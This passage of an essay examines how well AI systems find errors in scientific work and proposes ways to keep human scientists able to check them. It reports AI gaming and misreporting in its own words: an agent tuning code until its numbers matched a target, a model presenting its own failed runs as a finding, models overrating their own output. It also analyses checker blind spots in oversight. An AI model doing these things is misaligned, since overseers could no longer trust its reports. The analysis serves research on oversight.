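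Astra's score looked lower at first because Chandra and colleagues had marked several more of its answers wrong. When they consulted the specialists who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions. In every such case, the corrected solution agreed with Astra's. A supervisor who trusted the specialists over Astra would have replaced correct results with false ones.

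This is the best evidence against the need premise, at least for well-defined calculations, but it is also good evidence that experts are still useful. The specialists could use the disagreements to see where to look, but they had to go back through the physics to find out which result was right. A group without such specialists would have had no good way to choose between the two numbers.

One run of 50 problems can't distinguish a true error rate of 1 percent from one of 5 percent. More importantly, someone had already turned each problem into a question with a definite answer. Chandra and colleagues point out that physicists reach this stage only after choosing a theory and working out what to ask of it. The student's galaxy measurement could go wrong earlier, for example if nobody asked which galaxies the catalogue had missed.

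### How well models find errors in papers

A model that can do a calculation may still miss a mistake in someone else's. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested leading models and two commercial reviewing tools on them. The systems' performance varied greatly. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, made by deleting information from a paper, so missing information is evidently harder to notice than a false statement.

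Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than real ones. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) tested the tool, PAT, on 29 real errors in equations and proofs, all of which had led to a correction or retraction. PAT divides a paper into segments and uses more computation on the difficult ones. Separate agents examine each segment, and another agent combines their reports. In one paper, Gemini accepted a false claim about certain abstract spaces when given a single request, while PAT constructed a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem. However, Google was testing its own product, and retraction notices are public, so the model's training data may have included descriptions of some of these errors.

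Weaker models do much worse. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested several AI reviewers built on open models, and *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two older models.

| Checker | Errors to find | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| *BMJ* reviewers, 2008 | Nine major errors planted in each of three papers | About 30% on average |
| Two older models | 145 errors in manuscripts | 12%, or 22% when told to verify the paper |
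| *ProReviewer*, the best of several AI reviewers on open models | One error planted in each of 115 papers | 27% |
| Litvak's systems | 100 errors planted in ten papers | 30% to 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one request | 29 real errors in mathematics and computer science | 55% |
| PAT, built on the same model | The same 29 | 90% |

The errors differ too much between tests for the table to rank people against machines. It does show that the same model can find far more errors if someone organises the search well or simply tells it to verify. Some of *ProReviewer*'s failures were errors that the system had noted in its log but left out of the review.

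A checker that flags everything would find every error, so false alarms matter too. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) ran nine AI reviewers on unaltered papers and had a panel judge their objections. In astrophysics, the panel found fewer than 9 percent of each system's objections clearly false, except for two systems built on open models. But of the leading systems' objections to the papers' mathematics, it judged 30 percent false in astrophysics and 67 percent false in machine learning.

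If an AI reviewer marks the student's derivation as wrong, she therefore has to work out whether the reviewer is mistaken. Authors who tried PAT before submitting to two computer science conferences were better able to judge its feedback because they knew their own papers. Only 56 percent of respondents at one conference and 65 percent at the other called the feedback mostly or entirely factual, but over 90 percent at both found it helpful. At the second conference, 35 percent said PAT had found a theoretical gap that took more than an hour to fix.

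False alarms are a bigger problem when real errors are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 citations refer to papers that don't exist. A tool that catches 18 of them but flags 5 percent of the genuine citations will produce 49 false alarms, so nearly three in four of its flags will be wrong. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of tools that look for invented citations, found that some smaller models flagged more than 95 percent of the citations they checked. People who sort through mostly false alarms are likely to stop looking carefully, much as operators do with a machine that rarely fails.

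### Models judging their own work

Astra's record in physics doesn't carry over to research that requires deciding what a result means. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own work and grades them as it would grade an employee. In one task, which Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe in *We tried to automate Epoch*, Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set the limit on the length of their output too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

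The 22 percent was a real measurement, so a second system that reran the code would have confirmed it. To catch the mistake, a checker had to ask whether the models or the experiment had failed. Machine results in work of this kind clearly still contain errors that matter, so the first half of the need premise holds here.

In November 2026, Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. The models also preferred their own output to better human work. A laboratory that let such a model choose between its own analysis and a scientist's would sometimes discard the better one. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), also from Epoch, says in its subtitle that AI cannot yet do so but will claim that it can.

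Making models more capable may not remove their bias towards their own work. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models in which the more capable ones were no less biased, and sometimes more so. However, Garg's *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (2026) found that models scoring stories favoured their own family of models only slightly. The bias probably depends on the task. It can also arise without anything like loyalty, because a model whose standards lead it to write a cluttered report will apply the same standards when it grades one.

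### Errors that two checkers share

A laboratory can use a different model as the checker, but this helps only if the two models make different mistakes. Suppose AI agents produce 1,000 results, of which 50 are wrong. A checker that catches 80 percent of the errors misses 10. A second checker that is equally good and independent of the first catches eight of those, leaving two. If the second checker misses the same errors as the first, it catches none of the 10.

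The number of errors that remain is

errors left = 50 × (1 − p) × (1 − q)

where p is the share of all errors that the first checker catches, and q is the share of *the first checker's misses* that the second catches. A second checker's overall score says little about q. One that catches only half of all errors, but independently, leaves five. It is more useful here than a copy of the first checker, even though the copy would score 80 percent on its own.

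Shared blind spots can also make the results look safer than they are. Suppose there are 50 errors and each of two checkers finds 40. If the checkers are independent, on average 32 of the errors they find will be the same. Each will have found 80 percent of what the other found, so the laboratory can estimate that each catches about 80 percent of all errors and that about 50 exist. If the checkers have the same blind spots, they will find the same 40 errors, and the same calculation will suggest that they found every error even though they missed 10.

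Adding an independent checker also adds false alarms. If each checker wrongly flags 10 percent of the 950 correct results, one produces 95 false alarms and two independent ones together produce about 180. Someone then has to pick out 48 real errors from nearly 230 flags. Jayaram and colleagues give a more extreme example. If a model raises ten issues each time it reads a paper and has a 10 percent chance of finding the critical one, a person who runs it ten times has to sort through about 100 issues to find one serious error.

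Real systems fall between independent and identical. Litvak's best system caught 71 errors and missed 29, and the other systems caught 22 of those 29. In physics, models from different companies sometimes made the same mistake. On the spacetime problem, Google's Gemini and the Chinese model GLM both used the five-dimensional formulas without adapting them to four dimensions. Claude made a similar mistake in Schwartz's calculation when it borrowed a formula from a different physical system. Models may share a tendency to reuse published formulas that look right, but a few cases can't establish that.

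Garg cites research in which a model predicted its own behaviour better than another model trained on the same data could. Choosing a system to check an agent may therefore involve a trade-off, because a closely related system may understand the agent best but is also the most likely to miss the same errors.

A human checker can be useful without being better than the AI model. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared models with a human evaluator on papers about microbes and cancer. Of the four errors that the evaluator found in how results were presented, the models found only one, a miscalculated percentage. GPT-5 found three that the evaluator had missed. These numbers are small, and the models date from 2025. But if people and models tend to miss different errors, even a referee who catches only 30 percent of errors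 would find about three of the 10 that the first checker missed. She would be less useful if she had learned the subject from the same model and picked up its assumptions.

### Who checks the checker

If one AI system approves another's results, someone has to decide whether to trust that approval. A third system could check the second, but the same problem would then apply to the third. A proof assistant largely avoids this problem because it uses fixed rules that other programs can also apply, but no such rules exist for most scientific claims.

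More layers of checking also introduce their own errors. *PremiseCheck* (2026) describes software that looks for mistakes in peer reviews. In one set of reviews, 4.8 percent of the comments contained a factual error. The comments that the software rated most suspicious contained errors two to three times as often, so about 85 to 90 percent of them were still correct. An editor who relied on the software would have to check its ratings too.

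Human referees also need checking, as do those who check them, and science has managed by testing referees' judgements against observation and experiment. People can test an AI checker without understanding every result it approves, much as chemists test an analyser on a known sample. A laboratory can plant errors and count how many the AI catches, repeat some of the approved results by experiment, and record which ones later fail.

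This is a good reply, and it may be the only practical option. In *AI for Auto-Research*, Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe a system that produced 100 papers in 228 hours, far more than its users could examine closely. But the tests are weaker than they sound. In the example with one checker, 960 results pass, of which 10 are wrong. If the laboratory repeats 100 of them at random, it has about a one-in-three chance of missing all the wrong ones. Planting errors is a faster test, but it covers only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. Because the test included omissions, Litvak discovered that AI reviewers overlook them.

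The reply still depends on some people having considerable skill. To plant realistic errors, they need to know how analyses in their field go wrong. They also need to know how to run an experiment that would expose a false result, and to notice when a new problem is unlike the ones in the test. A field needs far fewer people for this than it would need to check every result, so the need premise holds mainly for fields as a whole, not for every scientist who uses AI.

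In *The Mirage of Autonomous AI Scientists*, Tan (2025) argues that AI cannot be held accountable for a choice, so whoever publishes a result must take responsibility for it and can't use "the AI said so" as an excuse. That is a sensible rule for deciding whom to blame, but it does not make results more reliable if the scientist who signs the paper cannot tell whether it is right.

The testers' answers need checking as well. If the specialists behind *TheoPhysEval* had been unable to rework their solutions, they would have marked several of Astra's correct answers as mistakes. Chandra and colleagues add that some of their problems would until recently have made good first projects for young researchers, but that supervisors should now assign them only as exercises. Physicists who can correct the solutions to such a test probably learned how by working on problems like these.

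## Proposals for keeping human scientists competent

If a field needs even a few people who can find errors that machines miss, it has to give them practice they may no longer get from ordinary research. Proposals would change how students train, how experienced scientists stay in practice, how AI tools respond, or what employers, conferences and funders reward. Most of the evidence for these proposals comes from classrooms, cockpits and airports, with little from laboratories.

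### Training students before they delegate

The most direct answer to the displacement premise is to have students do some of the work that an agent could do for them. The astrophysics student could spend her first few months reproducing a published measurement of galaxy clustering by hand. Comparing her result with the published one would show her whether she had made a mistake, which she often couldn't find out with a new measurement. Her supervisor should withhold the published value until she has committed to her own. Otherwise she could adjust her code until the numbers agree, as Nguyen's agent did.

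She might then use an agent only for kinds of analysis she has shown she can do alone. Some laboratories have milder rules. JRaviLab's *LLM use guidelines for research trainees*, from a group at the University of Colorado, tell trainees that their main goal is to develop independent thinking, "not to maximize efficiency". Trainees may use a language model to clean up their documentation but not to draft it. The group says it compiled the guidelines with a language model.

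The trial with software engineers indirectly supports this approach, but it was far too short to show whether six months of manual work makes someone better at checking AI results five years later.

The lost output is easier to estimate. If a student works without AI one day in five, and AI makes her twice as fast, her weekly output falls by 10 percent. If AI makes her ten times as fast, the loss is 18 percent. The loss can't exceed 20 percent, however good AI becomes. A supervisor can probably accept that for a year or two, but a ban lasting the whole doctorate would reduce output far more as AI improves.

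Call, Sanchez-Lanier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a research renaissance*, see AI more as a way into research. They argue that it lowers technical barriers, so that students with careful mentoring can take part in scientific inquiry sooner. A biology student who can't program might test her own hypothesis on a public dataset in her first year instead of her third. This would give her more practice at judgement if people learn it by choosing tests and interpreting results, but less if they learn it by debugging their own code.

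Both could be true of different skills, and experiments on AI and learning have had mixed results. Call and colleagues' argument, made in an opinion article, depends on mentoring, which supervisors have little incentive to provide once an agent can do a student's work. The student in the example also uses AI where she is least able to notice a mistake, so her mentor would have to know enough programming to catch it.

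### Practice for people who already have the skill

In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allow, such as when the workload is low. The agency reasoned that constant use of automation does not reinforce manual skills. Bainbridge had suggested a similar practice for control rooms thirty years earlier.

The pilots whom Casner and colleagues tested had kept their manual flying skills but not their navigation skills. This suggests that practicing the manual part of a job protects the wrong skill, or at least not the one most easily lost. An astronomer who sets aside a day a month to type her own code may be making a similar mistake. She would probably do better to take an agent's analysis, cover the result, and work out what it should be and how the analysis might have gone wrong.

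Airport baggage screeners get a different kind of practice. They hardly ever see a real bomb, so software inserts images of weapons into the X-rays of ordinary bags and reveals each one immediately after the screener's decision. Research has firmly established that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching for tools in cluttered pictures missed 7 percent when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only one picture in 100 did. This supports Bainbridge's reasoning about rare faults.

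Wolfe's group later found that people could see the rare targets as well as before but had become quicker to decide that nothing was there. Several attempts to correct this failed, but a short burst of practice with common targets and full feedback worked. People kept their better habits for a while after targets became rare again.

A laboratory could copy the airports' method. The astrophysics student checks about 200 analyses a year, of which perhaps one contains a serious error. If a colleague planted an error in one of every 20, she would see ten more a year. Bainbridge objected to deliberate failures because they could make people distrust the system, but revealing each planted error immediately, as the airports do, should keep the student from distrusting the agent. Somebody would have to write realistic errors, though one expert could supply many groups.

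It's uncertain how much the student would gain. The people in Wolfe's experiments searched simple pictures for a few seconds, while finding a wrong assumption in an analysis can take days. Planted errors also train people to find only the kinds that somebody has thought of. Still, the method requires few resources, and a supervisor could use it to find out which mistakes her group misses, which she could hardly learn from its published papers.

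The planted errors have to stay inside the laboratory. Sharp's *In the age of AI, we must double down on the skills* describes how a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström at the University of Gothenburg invented a disease called bixonimania in 2024 to see whether chatbots would spread it. Chatbots did spread it, even though the team had thanked a colleague at Starfleet Academy and stated in the article that it was made up. Other researchers then cited one of the fake preprints in a peer-reviewed paper, which the journal retracted.

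A researcher quoted by Scientific American more simply advises scientists to keep track of how much they hand over to AI and to question what it produces. This is sensible, but it can't replace a test because people are poor judges of their own skills.

### Tools that hold back the answer

Mol (2026), in *How to be a scientist in the age of AI*, suggests that scientists ask themselves whether they need to understand the answer to a question and, if they do, tell the AI not to give it. Mol has added a command to Claude Code that makes the model ask the user for a guess and then lead them through the problem with further questions.

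Mol's example comes from the Smoluchowski equation, which describes how particles collide and stick together. The rate at which particles of size k form is

½ Σ K(i, j) nᵢnⱼ, summed over all sizes i and j that add up to k

Here nᵢ is the number of particles of size i, and K measures how readily two sizes combine. Mol asked why the ½ is there. For size 3, the sum includes both i = 1, j = 2 and i = 2, j = 1, which count the same collisions twice, so the equation halves the sum. Someone who works this out may notice that for size 2 the sum has only one term, i = j = 1, and wonder why the equation halves that too. It does so because n particles form about n²/2 different pairs. If the model had just answered "to avoid double counting", the user might never have thought of the second question.

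Tools like this address the displacement premise without taking AI away, and the results so far are mildly encouraging. In the school mathematics trial by Bastani and colleagues, the guided tutor avoided the harm done by the ordinary chatbot but taught students no more than practice without AI did. Asking people for a prediction first may also make them less likely to accept what AI tells them uncritically. In a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, people followed wrong AI advice less often when the design forced them to think, for example by making them decide before they saw the advice. However, they gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most.

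That is a problem for any tool that users can switch off. Making a prediction first doesn't fully protect users either. The Swedish doctors in the eardrum study diagnosed every image before they saw the AI's advice and still often deferred to it, although some had probably forgotten their first answers by then. A tool could show the user's own prediction next to the AI's result.

Involving people more often can also make an agent less productive. Emami, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list 19 AI systems for research, and in seven of them people mainly comment on the finished output. The team also tested an agent built on GPT-5-mini on ten research tasks. It scored 0.39 on average when it worked alone. When it could ask the user questions, it asked only one. When it had to ask before every action, it asked 92 and its score fell to 0.24. Software answered every question with a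 standard instruction to continue, so the experiment measured the harm from interruptions but not the benefit of a scientist's advice. A scientist who had to answer 92 questions would probably stop reading them, so it makes more sense for an agent to stop at a few important decisions, such as the choice of method.

### Testing whether authors understand their work

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is a leading conference in theoretical computer science. Its programme committee writes in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to solve important problems without understanding them. The committee feared a flood of papers and talks by speakers who couldn't answer basic questions. For the 2027 conference, it therefore limited each author to five submissions and made the submissions public under the authors' names. It also required a video for each paper. Authors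 and reviewers may both use AI. The committee describes these rules as experiments.

STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require at least one author to explain the problem, the main results and the ideas behind the proofs in a 20 to 30 minute video. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides but have to give the talk themselves, on camera. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

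This gives authors who used AI a reason to study their own proofs. It is a weaker test of whether they could have found an error, because a speaker can leave out whatever she doesn't understand and viewers can't ask questions of a recording. Since only one author has to appear, a student may also have her name on a paper that only her supervisor can explain.

Despite the limit, STOC lists 1,665 submissions for 2027, up from about 800 at each of the two previous conferences. The committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600, or perhaps many more without new rules, so the limit may have prevented some. At 25 minutes each, the videos would total almost 700 hours, about seven for each of the 99 committee members. The committee will announce its decisions in February 2027, and until then nobody can say whether the talks exposed many authors who didn't understand their papers.

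In Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow welcomes that the video requirement makes it take more effort to submit a paper made from a few prompts. He worries that the submission limit might hurt students whose adviser has many projects, and that reviewers may mark down non-native English speakers. Authors can request an exception to any of the rules, which may help in some of these cases.

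The conference also requires authors to disclose substantial AI use. Gasarch (2026), in *What is the points of AI-disclosure?*, can't see what anyone should do with this information, since authors are already responsible for errors and referees should already look for them. That seems right with regard to competence, because disclosure doesn't show how well an author understands the work. A student who used AI to find her proof can understand it better than someone who used no AI understands his.

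Hiring committees could have more influence than conferences, because students pay attention to what gets people jobs. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, reports a proposal by a group of theory faculty that committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards and any number of earlier ones. Committees would also test more thoroughly whether the candidate understands those works, for instance in a "chalk talk" at a blackboard.

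The first rule weakens the incentive to produce as many papers as possible. If a committee reads only three papers, a fourth AI-assisted one doesn't help a candidate, so she can spend a few months working by hand instead. Huiberts points out in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* that many European institutions already work this way. The German and Dutch research funders judge applicants on a few chosen publications, and every hiring committee on which Huiberts has served asked for three. This shows that the practice is workable, but not that it produces better checkers. An agent could still produce all three papers, so the second rule is also necessary. The proposal also favors people who published a lot before July 2026 over students who started afterwards.

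Committees would also have to read the papers. When Fortnow was a department chair, he asked each candidate for one paper, and he isn't sure people always read it. He mentions that an AI system could interview candidates about their research but suspects departments would be uneasy about it. Their unease would be reasonable, because a department that can't tell whether a candidate understands her own work would also have trouble telling whether the AI had judged her correctly.

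Leef (2026), in *Let's Bring Back the Quodlibet*, wants universities to examine academic candidates orally. The model is the medieval quodlibet, in which a scholar answered questions on any subject the audience chose. Research POP's *How can PhD training use AI without outsourcing independent thought?* (2026) has similar questions for doctoral students, including whether they can explain the steps of an analysis after using a tool and whether they can recognise a convincing answer that misses the point.

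It is hard to pass an oral exam by relying on an AI agent's knowledge, but fluent answers can mislead examiners, as Collins showed when he passed for a gravitational-wave physicist. A better exam for this purpose would give candidates a computer and a few days to find the errors in a flawed analysis. Examiners would need much longer to prepare and mark this exam.

### What institutions can pay for or punish

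Nature's *The uncritical adoption of AI in science is alarming* asks whether science exists only to collect facts or also to sustain a community of people who understand them. If it does both, funders would have reason to pay for human training even where AI gets better results. Mol thinks universities should focus on understanding and leave the race for discoveries to AI companies. Universities might find it hard to justify this to governments that fund them for discoveries.

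So far, institutions have mostly restricted researchers' output. According to *Nature*, the US National Institutes of Health now accepts at most six grant proposals a year from each principal investigator. Such limits give reviewers more time per proposal, but they don't give scientists practice in the skills they need to check AI results.

Punishing careless work at least gives scientists a reason to check. Sharp describes a policy that the preprint server arXiv announced in May 2026, which bans authors from posting for a year if they clearly haven't checked a model's output, for example if they cite papers that don't exist. After the ban, they can post only papers that a respectable venue has accepted. Sharp welcomed the policy at first but then saw that it could also catch people who don't use AI, because scientists often copy references from papers they trust, and an AI system may have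 invented those references. She advises scientists to check everything and accept that the work will be slower.

*Knowledge preservation in the era of big science and AI* (2026) proposes moderated platforms where researchers would share practical know-how and experiments that found nothing. This addresses the practice premise, because people could learn by reading some of what they now learn only at the bench. But the failed weapons design textbook suggests that such platforms would supplement apprenticeship rather than replace it.

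Funders could also pay some scientists to repeat AI-produced results by hand. In a field of 1,000 scientists, having 50 do this one day a week would take the equivalent of ten full-time posts, or 1 percent of the field's labour. The field would get a group of specialists who keep their skills in use, and an estimate of how often its AI systems are wrong. This fits the evidence that a few specialists can protect a large field if they have access to the data and logs. The proposal's main weakness is recruitment, because repeating other people's work rarely helps anyone get a job. Funders would have to make the posts permanent, or persuade hiring committees to value finding an error as highly as producing a new result.

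### Fairness and enforcement

A laboratory that restricts AI on its own will publish less than its rivals, which will hurt its students when they look for jobs. This is a good reason to change the rules for everyone, but institutions need not wait until everyone agrees. In *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees* (2026), Harlev, a doctoral student at Cornell, asks hiring committees to state in this year's job advertisements which activities they will value, and then to reward them. Students can't sensibly choose slow work if they have to guess whether anyone will reward it. Small journals and conferences could make the same commitment, since they can decide quickly.

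Rules about how people work are also very hard to enforce. A supervisor can't see whether a student consulted a chatbot at home during her month without AI, and honest students would be at a disadvantage. Tests of what people can do avoid most of this problem. If a student can find the errors in an unfamiliar analysis during a supervised exam, it hardly matters how much AI she used to learn. Universities would do better to spend their effort on such tests than on policing the use of tools. They should hold the first test within about a year so that students who rely too much on AI find out well before their fourth year.

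### Which skills to protect first

Science has lost many skills without harm, and any programme to preserve skills risks training people for work that nobody will need. Canonne (2026), in *TCS, AI, and the Adults in the Room*, wants senior computer scientists to decide urgently what they are trying to preserve and why society pays them. Schaffner and Torgler, in *AI shifts scientific excellence from output to judgement*, list three skills: choosing questions, recognising failure and making decisions that others can audit. Few people would object to that list, but it is too general to help a department decide what to teach.

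How quickly a mistake shows is a more practical guide to which skills people need to keep. Bisht and colleagues compare mathematics, where a proof assistant rejects a bad step within seconds, with the search for new materials. Calculating whether a material is stable takes hours and gives only an indirect answer. Trying to make it can take months, and then someone has to interpret the result. Software can take over a skill fairly safely where feedback is quick and clear, but people need to keep the skill longer where feedback is slow and ambiguous.

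Bisht and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Ding and Li in which language models could extend known results in simulated research but consistently failed to notice anomalies that should have made them abandon a hypothesis. Newer models may do better, but if they don't, noticing anomalies is one of the most important skills for human scientists to keep. In 1982 Dan Shechtman saw a diffraction pattern with a fivefold symmetry that established theory ruled out for crystals. His colleagues were hostile for years, and he later won a Nobel Prize for the discovery. Human experts evidently aren't reliable at accepting anomalies either, but this discovery required only one scientist to trust his own reading of the pattern.

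| Skill | What else can catch the errors | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| Writing routine code, converting units | Automatic tests, usually within minutes | Low |
| Following every step of a formal proof | A proof assistant | Low for checking, higher for understanding |
| Deciding whether a definition or assumption fits the problem | Mostly other experts | High |
| Interpreting an ambiguous measurement | Another expert, or a further experiment that may take months | High |
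| Designing a test that could prove a result wrong | Very little, since a bad test simply passes | Highest |

The skills at the bottom of the table may depend on some at the top. Nguyen could question a meaningless number in his agent's code partly because he could read the code. A department that stopped teaching programming might therefore unintentionally damage its students' judgement. Nobody knows how much routine work a person must do before she can judge it well. Until someone finds out, it seems wise to cut such work gradually and keep testing the students who do less of it.

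If a field's reserve of specialists went several years without finding an error that AI checkers had missed, the field could reasonably stop funding them and spend the money on something else. But specialists who had lost their skills would find nothing either, so the field would first have to plant errors to test whether they could still find them.
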